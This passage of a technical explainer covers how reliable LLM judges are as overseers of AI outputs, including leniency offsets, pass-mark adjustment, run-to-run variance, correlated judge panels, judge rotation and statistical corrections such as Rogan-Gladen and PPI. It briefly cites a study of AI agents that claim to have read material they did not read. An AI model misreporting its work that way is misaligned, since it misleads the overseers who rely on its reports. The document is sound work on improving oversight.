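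An overseer could subtract only the part of the bias in these formulas that all comments share, because $\mu$ is specific to each comment. That shared part is an offset like Judge A's.

The bias also depends on the group. On a set of chatbot conversations that each had over 100 human safety ratings, all 16 models became less accurate as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated women who were Black or Latino. GPT-5.1's error grew because its bias rose. Narrower groups weren't always harder to estimate, though, and several models estimated the views of less-educated young men better than those of young people in general.

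The models were worse at predicting how the groups' reactions differed. When non-binary people and men predicted their own group's reactions, the predicted difference between the two groups on each comment had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual difference. For several models, the correlation was below 0.08.

A model's bias can also depend on its settings. Given a comment insulting all men, Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on estimated that 42% of non-binary people would call it toxic. Its reasoning was that the comment wasn't aimed at them, but the true figure was 89%. An overseer who has estimated a model's bias with reasoning off should estimate it again before switching reasoning on.

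### Moving the pass mark

The crossover doesn't arise for an overseer who releases or blocks individual outputs, and that overseer gets the full benefit of Judge A's low noise. The overseer can raise the pass mark by 1.5 instead of subtracting 1.5 from every score, since the effect is the same.

Suppose an output needs a true quality of 6 to be acceptable, and both judges' noise is normally distributed. Judge B passes an output of quality 4 whenever its noise exceeds 2 points, or one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time. Judge A scores the same output 5.5 on average. If the pass mark stays at 6, Judge A also passes the output whenever its noise exceeds one standard deviation, so it makes the mistake just as often. If the overseer raises the mark to 7.5 to correct for the offset, the noise must exceed four standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. If the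 50 labels led the overseer to underestimate the offset by two standard errors, the rate would still be only about 1 in 10,000.

These tiny rates depend heavily on the assumption that the judges' errors are normally distributed. A judge that badly misreads one output in a hundred makes large errors far more often than a normal distribution would produce. Under Cantelli's inequality, which covers any distribution with the same standard deviations, Judge A could pass the output up to 5.9% of the time and Judge B up to 50%. The rates also apply to one output scored once, whereas choosing the best of many candidates gives the judge many more chances to err.

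Most outputs are closer to the pass mark and harder to judge. If true quality is normally distributed around 6, Judge B gives the wrong verdict on about 35% of outputs. Judge A does worse with the mark at 6, getting about 41% wrong, but much better once the overseer raises the mark to 7.5, which cuts its errors to about 15%.

Signal detection theory explains why the same remedy doesn't work for Judge B. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of LLM overseers, uses the theory to separate a judge's criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem it needs before rejecting something, from its ability to tell good work from bad. The usual measure of that ability, $d'$, is the distance between the judge's average scores for good and bad work, divided by the standard deviation of its noise. For outputs two points apart in quality, $d'$ is 4 for Judge A and 1 for Judge B. Moving the pass mark changes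 the criterion but not $d'$.

Judges with similar accuracy can have very different criteria. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had ten models, in 60 configurations, mark answers to difficult exam questions against a known solution. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. But on questions where nearly all configurations agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by failing correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by passing incorrect ones. The researchers took most of the verdicts they treated as correct from the judges' own near-unanimous votes, so the results are better evidence of how the judges differ than of how accurate they are.

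*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that comparing two judges at their default settings is unfair, since each could have been stricter or more lenient. The overseer can't adjust the pass mark of a judge that returns only pass or fail. The paper's solution is to ask for a graded score and apply a pass mark to it.

Peer review offers a test of this on real data. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, on a scale of 1 to 10. Its scores averaged 2.13 points above the human reviewers'. With a pass mark of 6, it rejected only 4.3% of the papers that the reviewers had scored below 6.

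They then repeated the exercise on all 11,513 scored submissions, moving the mark until the model rejected 59.5% of them, the same share that reviewers had scored below 6. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.004 to 0.112. This was better than ranking the papers through head-to-head comparisons, which needed about four times as many calls to the model.

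Agreement was still poor. The kappa between a single human reviewer and the average of the others was 0.341. In the smaller sample, 97% of the model's scores were between 6 and 8, so they hardly separated strong papers from weak ones, and no pass mark could fix that. Huang and Zhou also set the mark using the true rejection rate, which an overseer would have to estimate from human labels.

Coarse scores also limit the correction. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 counted whole claims, so no pass mark could exactly offset its average leniency of 0.46 claims. Without adjustment, its pass/fail decisions were right 96% of the time when an answer needed four claims to pass and 90% when it needed six. The average answer contained about 5.5 claims, so many answers were close to the pass mark of six.

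### Comparing two systems

When the overseer compares two systems, a shared offset cancels without any labels. If Judge A scores $n$ outputs from each system, the difference between its average scores is

$$(\bar q_1 + b + \bar\varepsilon_1) - (\bar q_2 + b + \bar\varepsilon_2) = (\bar q_1 - \bar q_2) + (\bar\varepsilon_1 - \bar\varepsilon_2).$$

The remaining noise has variance $2\sigma_A^2/n$ for Judge A and $2\sigma_B^2/n$ for Judge B. Judge B's variance is 16 times as large at every sample size, so Judge B never becomes the more accurate choice as $n$ grows. To reduce the judge's contribution to the standard error to 0.1 points, the overseer needs 50 outputs per system with Judge A and 800 with Judge B.

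The scores in *CyclicJudge* show both the cancellation and its limits. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash gave itself an average of 9.88 and gave GPT-5.2 9.71. Llama 3.3 70B scored both models 0.9 points lower, at 8.98 and 8.81, so the gap was still 0.17 points. The gap was 0.19 under Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.11 under Qwen 2.5 7B. But GPT-5.2 scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini 3 Flash.

Differential error makes comparing models more fragile than measuring one, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. If Judge A's offsets for two systems differ by $d$, the difference adds $d^2$ to the squared error of the comparison. Judge A then beats an unbiased Judge B only when

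$$n < \frac{2(\sigma_B^2 - \sigma_A^2)}{d^2} = \frac{7.5}{d^2}.$$

A difference of 0.2 points puts this crossover at about 190 outputs per system.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found judges on both sides of this divide. They had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, each with an existing vote from one user. Like Judge B, a single vote is an unbiased but noisy sign of which system users prefer. For 23 pairs of systems with a clear winner, they measured how many verdicts were needed to reproduce the users' overall preference in at least 95% of repeated samples.

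Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while user votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. But Claude Opus 5.5 failed to reach the 95% level on eight pairs at any sample size tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16. This shows that Haiku's preferences are closer than Opus's to those of Arena's users, not that Haiku judges quality better. On the pairs where a judge failed, its win rate was either on the wrong side of 50% or too close to 50% for the sample sizes tested to be conclusive. If it was on the wrong side, more verdicts would only make the overseer more confident in the wrong answer.

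## Reducing noise with repeated runs and panels of judges

An overseer can use human labels to correct Judge A, and can reduce Judge B's noise by averaging repeated runs, which needs no labels but takes more calls to the model. Averaging $k$ independent runs divides the run-to-run variance by $k$, so 16 runs would bring Judge B's noise down to Judge A's if all of that noise varied between runs. But averaging does not reduce error that stays the same each time Judge B scores an item, so Judge B can match Judge A only if that error accounts for less than a sixteenth of Judge B's variance.

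An overseer who wants an average over many outputs usually has a better use for the extra calls. With $n$ outputs and $k$ runs on each, the judge's noise contributes

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

to the variance of the average, where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the fixed errors and $\sigma_w^2$ that of the run-to-run noise. For a given number of calls, $nk$, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as $n$ grows, so judging new outputs is better than judging old ones again. Repeated runs make more sense for decisions about single outputs, or when there are no more outputs to judge.

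In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spacecraft trajectory problem five times each. Averaging the five runs raised reliability from 0.748 for a single run to 0.937, which matches the prediction of a standard formula for independent runs: 5 × 0.748/(1 + 4 × 0.748) = 0.937. Both figures measure only how consistently Gemini scored the solutions, not how accurately.

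### How often judges change their verdicts

Measured rates of disagreement between identical runs range from almost zero to more than a fifth. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each on comparisons from MT-Bench. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

Some newer judges are much more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether an AI agent that had not read everything it was supposed to admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. Its verdict was the same in all eight runs for 91.1% of the 774 cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five decision models, which return a choice and its probability, twice on 50 pairs of answers. Four repeated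 every choice and the fifth repeated 96%. But in a small check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an LLM judge called Luna repeated its earlier verdict on only 71 of 82 pairs.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) gives the most detailed recent measurement of how much a judge's verdicts vary between identical runs. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, in both orders, at temperature zero. Between runs, the verdict (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point out of 100, because the changes went both ways. Between the first two runs, verdicts shifted towards one model on 56 prompts and towards the other on 49. A judge can therefore be consistent enough to compare two models overall even when it is too erratic to label individual answers for training.

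The changes were concentrated in close calls. Verdicts changed 43% of the time on prompts that had tied in a separate run, compared with about 5% on prompts where the judge had shown a strong preference. An overseer therefore needs more runs than the average flip rate suggests. If every question had the 13.6% flip rate that Yagubyan found on average, a majority vote over three runs would match the judge's long-run majority about 95% of the time, but reaching that level actually took 11 runs. On a question that splits a judge 54 to 46, even a vote over 11 runs picks the majority side only about 60% of the time. The split itself is then the useful result, because it shows that the judge can barely separate the two answers.

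Rerunning the judge does little to improve rankings of models. Ayyagari calculated that in a ten-model Arena-Hard ranking, five to seven of the nine neighbouring pairs, depending on the judge, would be statistically indistinguishable even if the judge had no run-to-run noise. The 500 prompts are too few to separate them. Run-to-run noise made at most one more pair indistinguishable.

An overseer can also make a judge more repeatable by changing its instructions, but this may introduce bias. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning, disagreement between runs fell from 21.2% to 5.6%. The overall score also fell by 4.09 points, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The shorter prompt dropped several other instructions too, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. Without human labels, we can't tell which version was more accurate.

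Haldar and Hockenmaier had human labels for whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Turning off random word choice made all three judges slightly less accurate than a typical single run. A majority vote over three runs raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Qwen 3 rose from 79.4% to 80.6%, so the vote removed only a small part of its error. Most of the remaining error is probably bias or error that repeats each time the judge sees the same item.

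### Why nine judges count as about two

A panel of different models should do better than repeated runs of one model, because a summary that confuses one judge may not confuse another. How much better depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose $k$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. As with correlated estimates of a group's opinion, only part of that variance shrinks with averaging, and the judges' average has variance $r\sigma^2 + (1-r)\sigma^2/k$. Independent judges would achieve the same variance with a panel of size

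$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r},$$

which is the effective number of votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches $1/r$ and never exceeds it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured $r$ for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors made by the systems that grade AI training, cites this result.

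The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the panel would have reached about 94% if the judges had erred independently. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although an overseer would need human labels to know which judge was best. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

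The panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, so the judges' shared errors don't seem to come only from the many pairs that divide people too. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature changed almost nothing, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Using models from different companies didn't help much either. Each of the three most correlated pairs of judges combined models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

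With these figures, a panel of judges like Judge B can't match Judge A's low noise on single outputs. Nine judges with Judge B's noise and Kohli's correlation would have a combined standard deviation of 1.35, and an unlimited number would have 1.25. Matching Judge A's standard deviation of 0.5 takes 16 effective votes, which is possible only if the correlation is below 1/16, or about 0.06. The formula also leaves out any constant offset that the judges share, so if every judge is 1.5 points too lenient, the panel's average will be too.

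Stronger judges seem to share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, had errors that correlated at 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. *STRIVE* (2026) found a similar pattern on a different task, where errors correlated at 0.49 among the better judges and 0.27 between better and worse ones.

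The frontier judges shared few errors with the small models. The number of effective votes on a panel rises as its judges' errors overlap less, and adding five small judges to a panel of six frontier ones raised it from 1.88 to 3.83. The majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves. An overseer who chooses a panel by effective votes alone may therefore end up with diverse but weaker judges.

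Overlapping errors also make comparisons look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs, each with ten votes, and tested whether the judges preferred one set of answers to the other. In one category, 28% of samples gave a significant result when the test treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but not when it counted each pair once. An overseer should therefore average the votes on each item first and calculate the margin of error across items.

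### Taking turns

Panels remove one kind of bias, the differences in leniency between their members. Having every judge score every answer is expensive, but *CyclicJudge* gets the same benefit by having the judges take turns.

The method starts from a model of the score that judge $\ell$ gives to a system's $j$th answer to question $i$:

$$X_{ij\ell} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_{ij} + \gamma_\ell + \varepsilon_{ij\ell}.$$

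Here $\mu$ is the average score that the whole panel would give the system. The term $\alpha_i$ is the effect of the question, $\beta_{ij}$ is the variation between the system's answers to the same question, and $\gamma_\ell$ is the judge's leniency relative to the rest of the panel. Everything else goes into $\varepsilon_{ij\ell}$. Suppose an overseer picks $K$ judges at random from a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$, and each scores $m$ answers to each of $n$ questions. The variance of the system's average score is then

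$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}} - K}{K_{\text{tot}} - 1}.$$

The last term doesn't contain $n$, so adding questions doesn't reduce it. On MT-Bench, it accounted for over 94% of the variance when one judge scored one answer per question. It disappears when every judge in the panel takes part.

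Suppose the overseer can make $B$ judge calls per question. It can have the full panel score each answer, pick a random judge for each new answer, or rotate through the judges. In the rotation, the first judge scores the first answer, the second judge scores the second, and so on, starting again after the last judge. Every judge then does an equal share of the scoring, so the values of $\gamma_\ell$ cancel because they sum to zero. With only one call per question, the overseer shuffles the questions and rotates the judges across them.

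The table compares the three for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions, with five judges and five calls per question.

| Use of the calls | Variance, apart from the question term | For Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All judges score each answer | $(K_{\text{tot}}\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/nB$ | 0.0070 |
| A random judge scores each answer | $(\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/nB$ | 0.0067 |
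| Judges score answers in rotation | $(\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/nB$ | 0.0044 |

Across the five systems tested, rotation cut this variance by 27% to 40% compared with random assignment. The question term, $\sigma_\alpha^2/n$, is the same for all three methods. For Qwen it is 0.019, larger than any figure in the table. If the 80 questions are a sample of a wider range of tasks, rotation cuts Qwen's total variance by only about 9%, and adding questions would help more.

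The larger gain comes from using more than one judge. With five calls per question on MT-Bench, a single judge picked a different best system than the full panel did in 51% of repeated samples. The figure was 33% for random assignment, 27% for the full panel on fewer answers and 20% for rotation. On MindEval, which has 50 simulated mental health support conversations, a single judge differed from the full panel in 20% of samples, while all three ways of using the panel always matched its choice.

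All of these results depend on treating the panel's average as the truth. If five judges are too lenient by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 points, rotation evens out the differences between them but leaves an average offset of 1.5, the same as Judge A's. Removing that offset still requires human labels.

### Voting compared with correcting the bias

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), the study behind AICET's finding that judges approve too much, tested both approaches on the same data. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Between 86.5% and 95.4% of each model's feedback was valid, and the aim was to estimate that share from the judges' verdicts.

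Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so no voting rule could have caught it.

The researchers compared two ways of voting. A majority vote passes an item if at least eight of the 14 judges call it valid. A minority veto fails an item if at least four call it invalid, which counteracts the judges' tendency to approve.

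Their third method, a regression, estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity and corrects for them. It applies the pass-rate equation behind the Rogan–Gladen formula to every pair of model and judge at once. Fourteen models and 14 judges give 196 observed pass rates, from which the regression estimates 42 unknowns: one valid share per model and two error rates per judge. Lenient judges and good feedback can produce the same pass rates, and without any human labels the regression was off by up to 15.8 percentage points. The researchers therefore added a penalty for estimates that differ from the human-labelled values, with the heaviest weight on specificity.

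In the best-known results, the majority vote had an error of 14.8 points, the veto 2.8 and the regression 1.2, but these figures don't come from the same data. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable, often because a judge had not followed the required format. The researchers repaired many of them, reducing the share to 3.5%.

| Method | Verdicts | Use of human labels | Error in points |
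|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Unrepaired | None | 14.8, largest |
| Majority vote | Repaired | None | 4.8, largest |
| Minority veto | Unrepaired | To choose the threshold of four | 4.4, largest |
| Minority veto | Repaired | To choose the threshold of four | 2.8, largest |
| Regression | Unrepaired | To estimate the judges' errors, from five models | 1.2, average |

Ten of the majority vote's 14.8 points therefore came from missing verdicts, which count against an item when it needs eight votes to pass. The regression's 1.2 also isn't directly comparable, because it is the average error across six tests, each using labels from five models to predict the sixth. The regression still seems to be the better method, since even its worst prediction on the unrepaired data was closer than the veto's 4.4 points, but its advantage is much smaller than 14.8 against 1.2 suggests.

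The six models were also so similar that an overseer could have estimated each one's share quite well without any judges. Guessing 91% for every model would have been wrong by at most 4.5 points, slightly better than the majority vote on repaired data. Predicting each model's share from the average of the other five would have been wrong by 2.3 points on average, about twice the regression's error.

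The veto's accuracy depends on the same similarity. It passed 95.5% of valid feedback and caught only 30.9% of invalid feedback. When about 92% of feedback is valid, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If only 70% were valid, a veto with the same error rates would pass about 88% of feedback, which is 18 points too high. The regression avoids this problem because it estimates the two error rates separately.

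It does so by assuming that each judge makes errors at the same rates whichever model it is judging. When judges are this lenient, even small departures from those rates can distort the estimate. For example, a judge might have an assumed sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, and be judging a model whose feedback is 93% valid. If the judge's sensitivity for that model is really 97%, correcting its pass rate with the assumed figures gives an estimate of 97% valid. Using 14 judges reduces this error only to the extent that their rates don't all depart in the same direction.

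## Recovering a true pass rate from a judge's verdicts

Jain and colleagues' regression used verdicts from 14 judges on 14 models. Most overseers have one judge, its verdicts on a large test set and a few hundred human labels, and they want to estimate what share of the outputs is actually good. They can use the Rogan–Gladen method, which estimates the judge's error rates from the labels and corrects its pass rate for them. Or they can use prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human pass rate and refines it with the judge's verdicts.

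### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The estimator comes from the earlier equation for a judge's pass rate. With $Se$ for sensitivity, $Sp$ for specificity and $\theta$ for the true pass rate, it is

$$p = (1 - Sp) + J\theta.$$

Subtracting $1 - Sp$ from both sides and dividing by $J$ gives the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{J}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the share of people who test positive.

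If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so that $J$ is 0.6, passes 60% of 1,000 outputs, the formula gives a true pass rate of (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 50%. With 500 good outputs and 500 bad ones, the judge would pass 450 of the good and 150 of the bad, which adds up to the 600 it passed.

This judge's raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the outputs are good and too low when more than 75% are. It passes 42% of outputs when 20% are good, but only 84% when 90% are good. At 75%, its wrong passes and wrong fails cancel, so the raw rate is exactly right.

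Because the overseer has to estimate all three inputs, the formula can produce impossible answers. With the error rates above, a raw pass rate of 25% gives −8%, and one of 93% gives 105%. The usual remedy is to round such estimates to 0% or 100%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested a Bayesian alternative whose estimates always fall between 0% and 100%. Across almost a million simulated data sets, the Bayesian method's errors were slightly smaller than Rogan–Gladen's.

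The formula is no help when the judge's verdicts carry no signal. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check AI agents handling transactions, includes a batch in which the judge flagged no failures. Rescaling zero still gives zero, so only human labels could show how many failures there were. The study reports that its judge catches about a fifth of failure patterns. When a judge that catches a fifth of failures flags 10% of outputs, the true failure rate is 50% if it never flags a good output, 33% if it wrongly flags 5% of good outputs, and zero if it wrongly flags 10% of them.

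This problem affects even good judges when the thing being detected is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews into similar and not similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Its error rate on the dissimilar pairs was therefore 3.2%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of some group of pairs similar, the formula would give a true share of about 2%, but a true share of zero would also be consistent with the data.

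The same method works for ratings with more than two levels. For each rating an output could deserve, the overseer estimates how often the judge gives each of the other ratings, and then inverts the table of error rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that rated conference papers on a six-point scale and avoided the extremes. Of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept", but the judge gave that rating to about 312, and the correction reduced this to 265. But a six-point scale requires estimating 30 separate error rates, and the corrected counts varied two to five times as much between simulations as the raw ones.

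### Why the error grows as 1/J²

Dividing by $J$ removes the bias, but it also magnifies every sampling error in the estimate. Suppose the calibration set contains $m_1$ good outputs and $m_0$ bad ones. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right].$$

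The terms in the brackets come from errors in the judge's pass rate, specificity and sensitivity. An error of one point in the pass rate moves the estimate by $1/J$ points. The same error in the specificity moves it by $1/J$ times the share of outputs that are bad, and in the sensitivity by $1/J$ times the share that are good. Variance is measured in squared units, so the factor outside the brackets is $1/J^2$.

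Suppose the overseer in the example has 1,000 verdicts and labels for 100 good and 100 bad outputs. The terms in brackets add up to 0.00024 + 0.000525 + 0.000225 = 0.00099. Dividing by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00275, so the standard error is 5.2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 40% to 60%. The raw rate's interval is narrower, 57% to 63%, but doesn't contain the true value of 50%. Collecting more verdicts barely helps, since an unlimited number would still leave a standard error of 4.6 points.

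With a weaker judge, the margin of error soon becomes too wide to be useful. The lenient judges in Jain and colleagues' study had a $J$ of around 0.2. If the bracketed expression were still 0.00099, that $J$ would raise the standard error to almost 16 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues simulated the judge in this example 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates from 0% to 100%, again with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels. The ordinary 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values. Their interval around the corrected rate contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every value.

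Lang and Reiczigel's method for computing a confidence interval adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary mistake to each group of labeled outputs, good and bad, before calculating the judge's error rates. Without this step, a judge that caught all 20 bad outputs in a small calibration set would count as perfect, with no uncertainty about its specificity. With it, the estimate is 21 out of 22, or 95%. In Flor and colleagues' simulations, this interval and the Bayesian one contained the true value about as often as they should. The older methods, most of which treat the error rates as known, contained it much less often.

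### When the raw rate is closer to the truth

A correction replaces bias with noise, and sometimes the noise is worse. The corrected rate has almost no bias but a larger variance than the raw one, so correcting brings the overseer closer to the truth only if

$$(p - \theta)^2 > \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) - \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

In the example, the raw rate is 10 points too high, so its squared bias is 0.01 and the correction is clearly worthwhile. But if the true pass rate were between about 63% and 87%, the raw rate would have a smaller expected error than the corrected one. Ten times as many labels would narrow that range to roughly 69% to 80%. An overseer can't be sure the true rate is in that range, because the true rate is what they are trying to estimate. Even if it is, the usual margin of error around the raw rate would be misleading because it leaves out the bias.

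Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena by estimating how often each of six older models beat its opponents. They used 10% of the human votes for calibration and repeated the test with 100 random splits of the data. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, while the gap was only about 6 points between GPT-4 and Claude-v1, neighbours at the top of the ranking, and between Alpaca-13B and FastChat-T5, neighbours further down.

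They then checked how often three other judges put all six models in the right order.

| Judge | Votes used for calibration | Right order, raw | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already gave the right order in most splits, and the correction mainly added noise. Using 40% of the votes for calibration made the correction worthwhile, but it also left fewer votes in the test set, which helps explain why the raw verdicts then gave the right order less often.

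### Dividing the labels between good and bad outputs

An overseer with a fixed number of labels can reduce the variance by choosing how many go to good outputs and how many to bad ones. When the judge is fairly accurate, Lee and colleagues show that the best ratio is approximately

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-Sp}{1-Se}}.$$

They suggest first labelling about ten good and ten bad outputs to estimate the error rates roughly. In the example, where the judge passes 60%, the formula recommends 107 bad outputs and 93 good ones, so an even split is nearly as good. If 90% of the outputs are good, the same judge passes 84%, and the formula recommends about 50 bad and 150 good, which lowers the standard error from 5.0 points with an even split to 4.3.

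The overseer doesn't know which outputs are bad until someone has labelled them. Labelling only the outputs that the judge failed would make its specificity look too high, because the sample would leave out bad outputs that the judge wrongly passed. A safer source is an older collection of outputs that already have human labels, provided the judge makes the same mistakes on them as on the new ones.

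The balance is most lopsided when bad outputs are rare. Suppose 1% of the posts on a platform break its rules, and a judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The judge then flags 1.89% of all posts, nearly twice the true rate. Correcting this requires a precise estimate of the wrong-flag rate, which takes many labels on harmless posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) sizes its labelling budget on this basis. When wrong flags are much rarer than flags overall, it recommends monitoring the error rates rather than applying the correction automatically.

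The paper also notes that a platform usually cares about how often people see harmful posts, so a mistake on a widely viewed post should count for more. If the judge does worse on popular posts, error rates measured on an unweighted sample will give the wrong correction.

### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan–Gladen uses human labels only to learn the judge's error rates. But if people labelled a random sample of the outputs, the labels are also direct evidence of how many outputs are good. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2023, also uses this evidence.

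PPI is the pass/fail version of subtracting Judge A's offset. The overseer calculates the judge's pass rate on the test set, finds how far its pass rate exceeds the human one on the calibration set, and subtracts the difference:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p_{\text{test}} - (\hat p_{\text{cal}} - \hat\theta_{\text{cal}}).$$

Here $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the judge's pass rate on the calibration set and $\hat\theta_{\text{cal}}$ is the human one. Suppose people label 200 random outputs and pass 100 of them, while the judge passes 90 of those 100 and 30 of the 100 that people failed. The judge's pass rate is then 60% and the human one is 50%. If the judge also passes 60% of the test set, the overseer subtracts the 10-point difference and gets 50%. This correction doesn't divide by $J$, so it doesn't magnify the error.

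However, PPI takes the judge's verdicts at face value, which is too generous for a weak judge. Rearranging the formula makes this easier to see, and adding a weight, $\lambda$, turns it into PPI++, the tuned version:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \hat\theta_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}}).$$

The estimate starts from the human pass rate on the calibration set. If the judge passes more of the test set than of the calibration set, the calibration set probably has a slightly lower pass rate by chance, so the estimate moves up. The weight $\lambda$ controls how far it moves. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. If the calibration set is random, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, so the overseer can pick the weight that minimizes its variance.

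Chen and colleagues derive that weight, and for pass/fail verdicts it has a simple meaning. In the example, 75% of the outputs that the judge passes are good (450 of 600), compared with 12.5% of those it fails (50 of 400). One extra pass from the judge is therefore worth 0.625 of a good output, not a whole one. The best weight is this difference multiplied by $n/(n+m)$, which allows for sampling error in the test set:

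$$\lambda^* = 0.625 \times \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}200} \approx 0.52.$$

The table compares the methods for this judge, with 1,000 verdicts and 200 random labels. The last column shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Standard error, in points | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.2 | 91 |
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 200 |
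| PPI | 3.4 | 210 |
| PPI++ | 2.9 | 291 |

The ranking of the three corrections doesn't depend on the example. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge with a positive $J$. They also prove that with pass/fail verdicts, no method of this kind is more precise than optimally weighted PPI++. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

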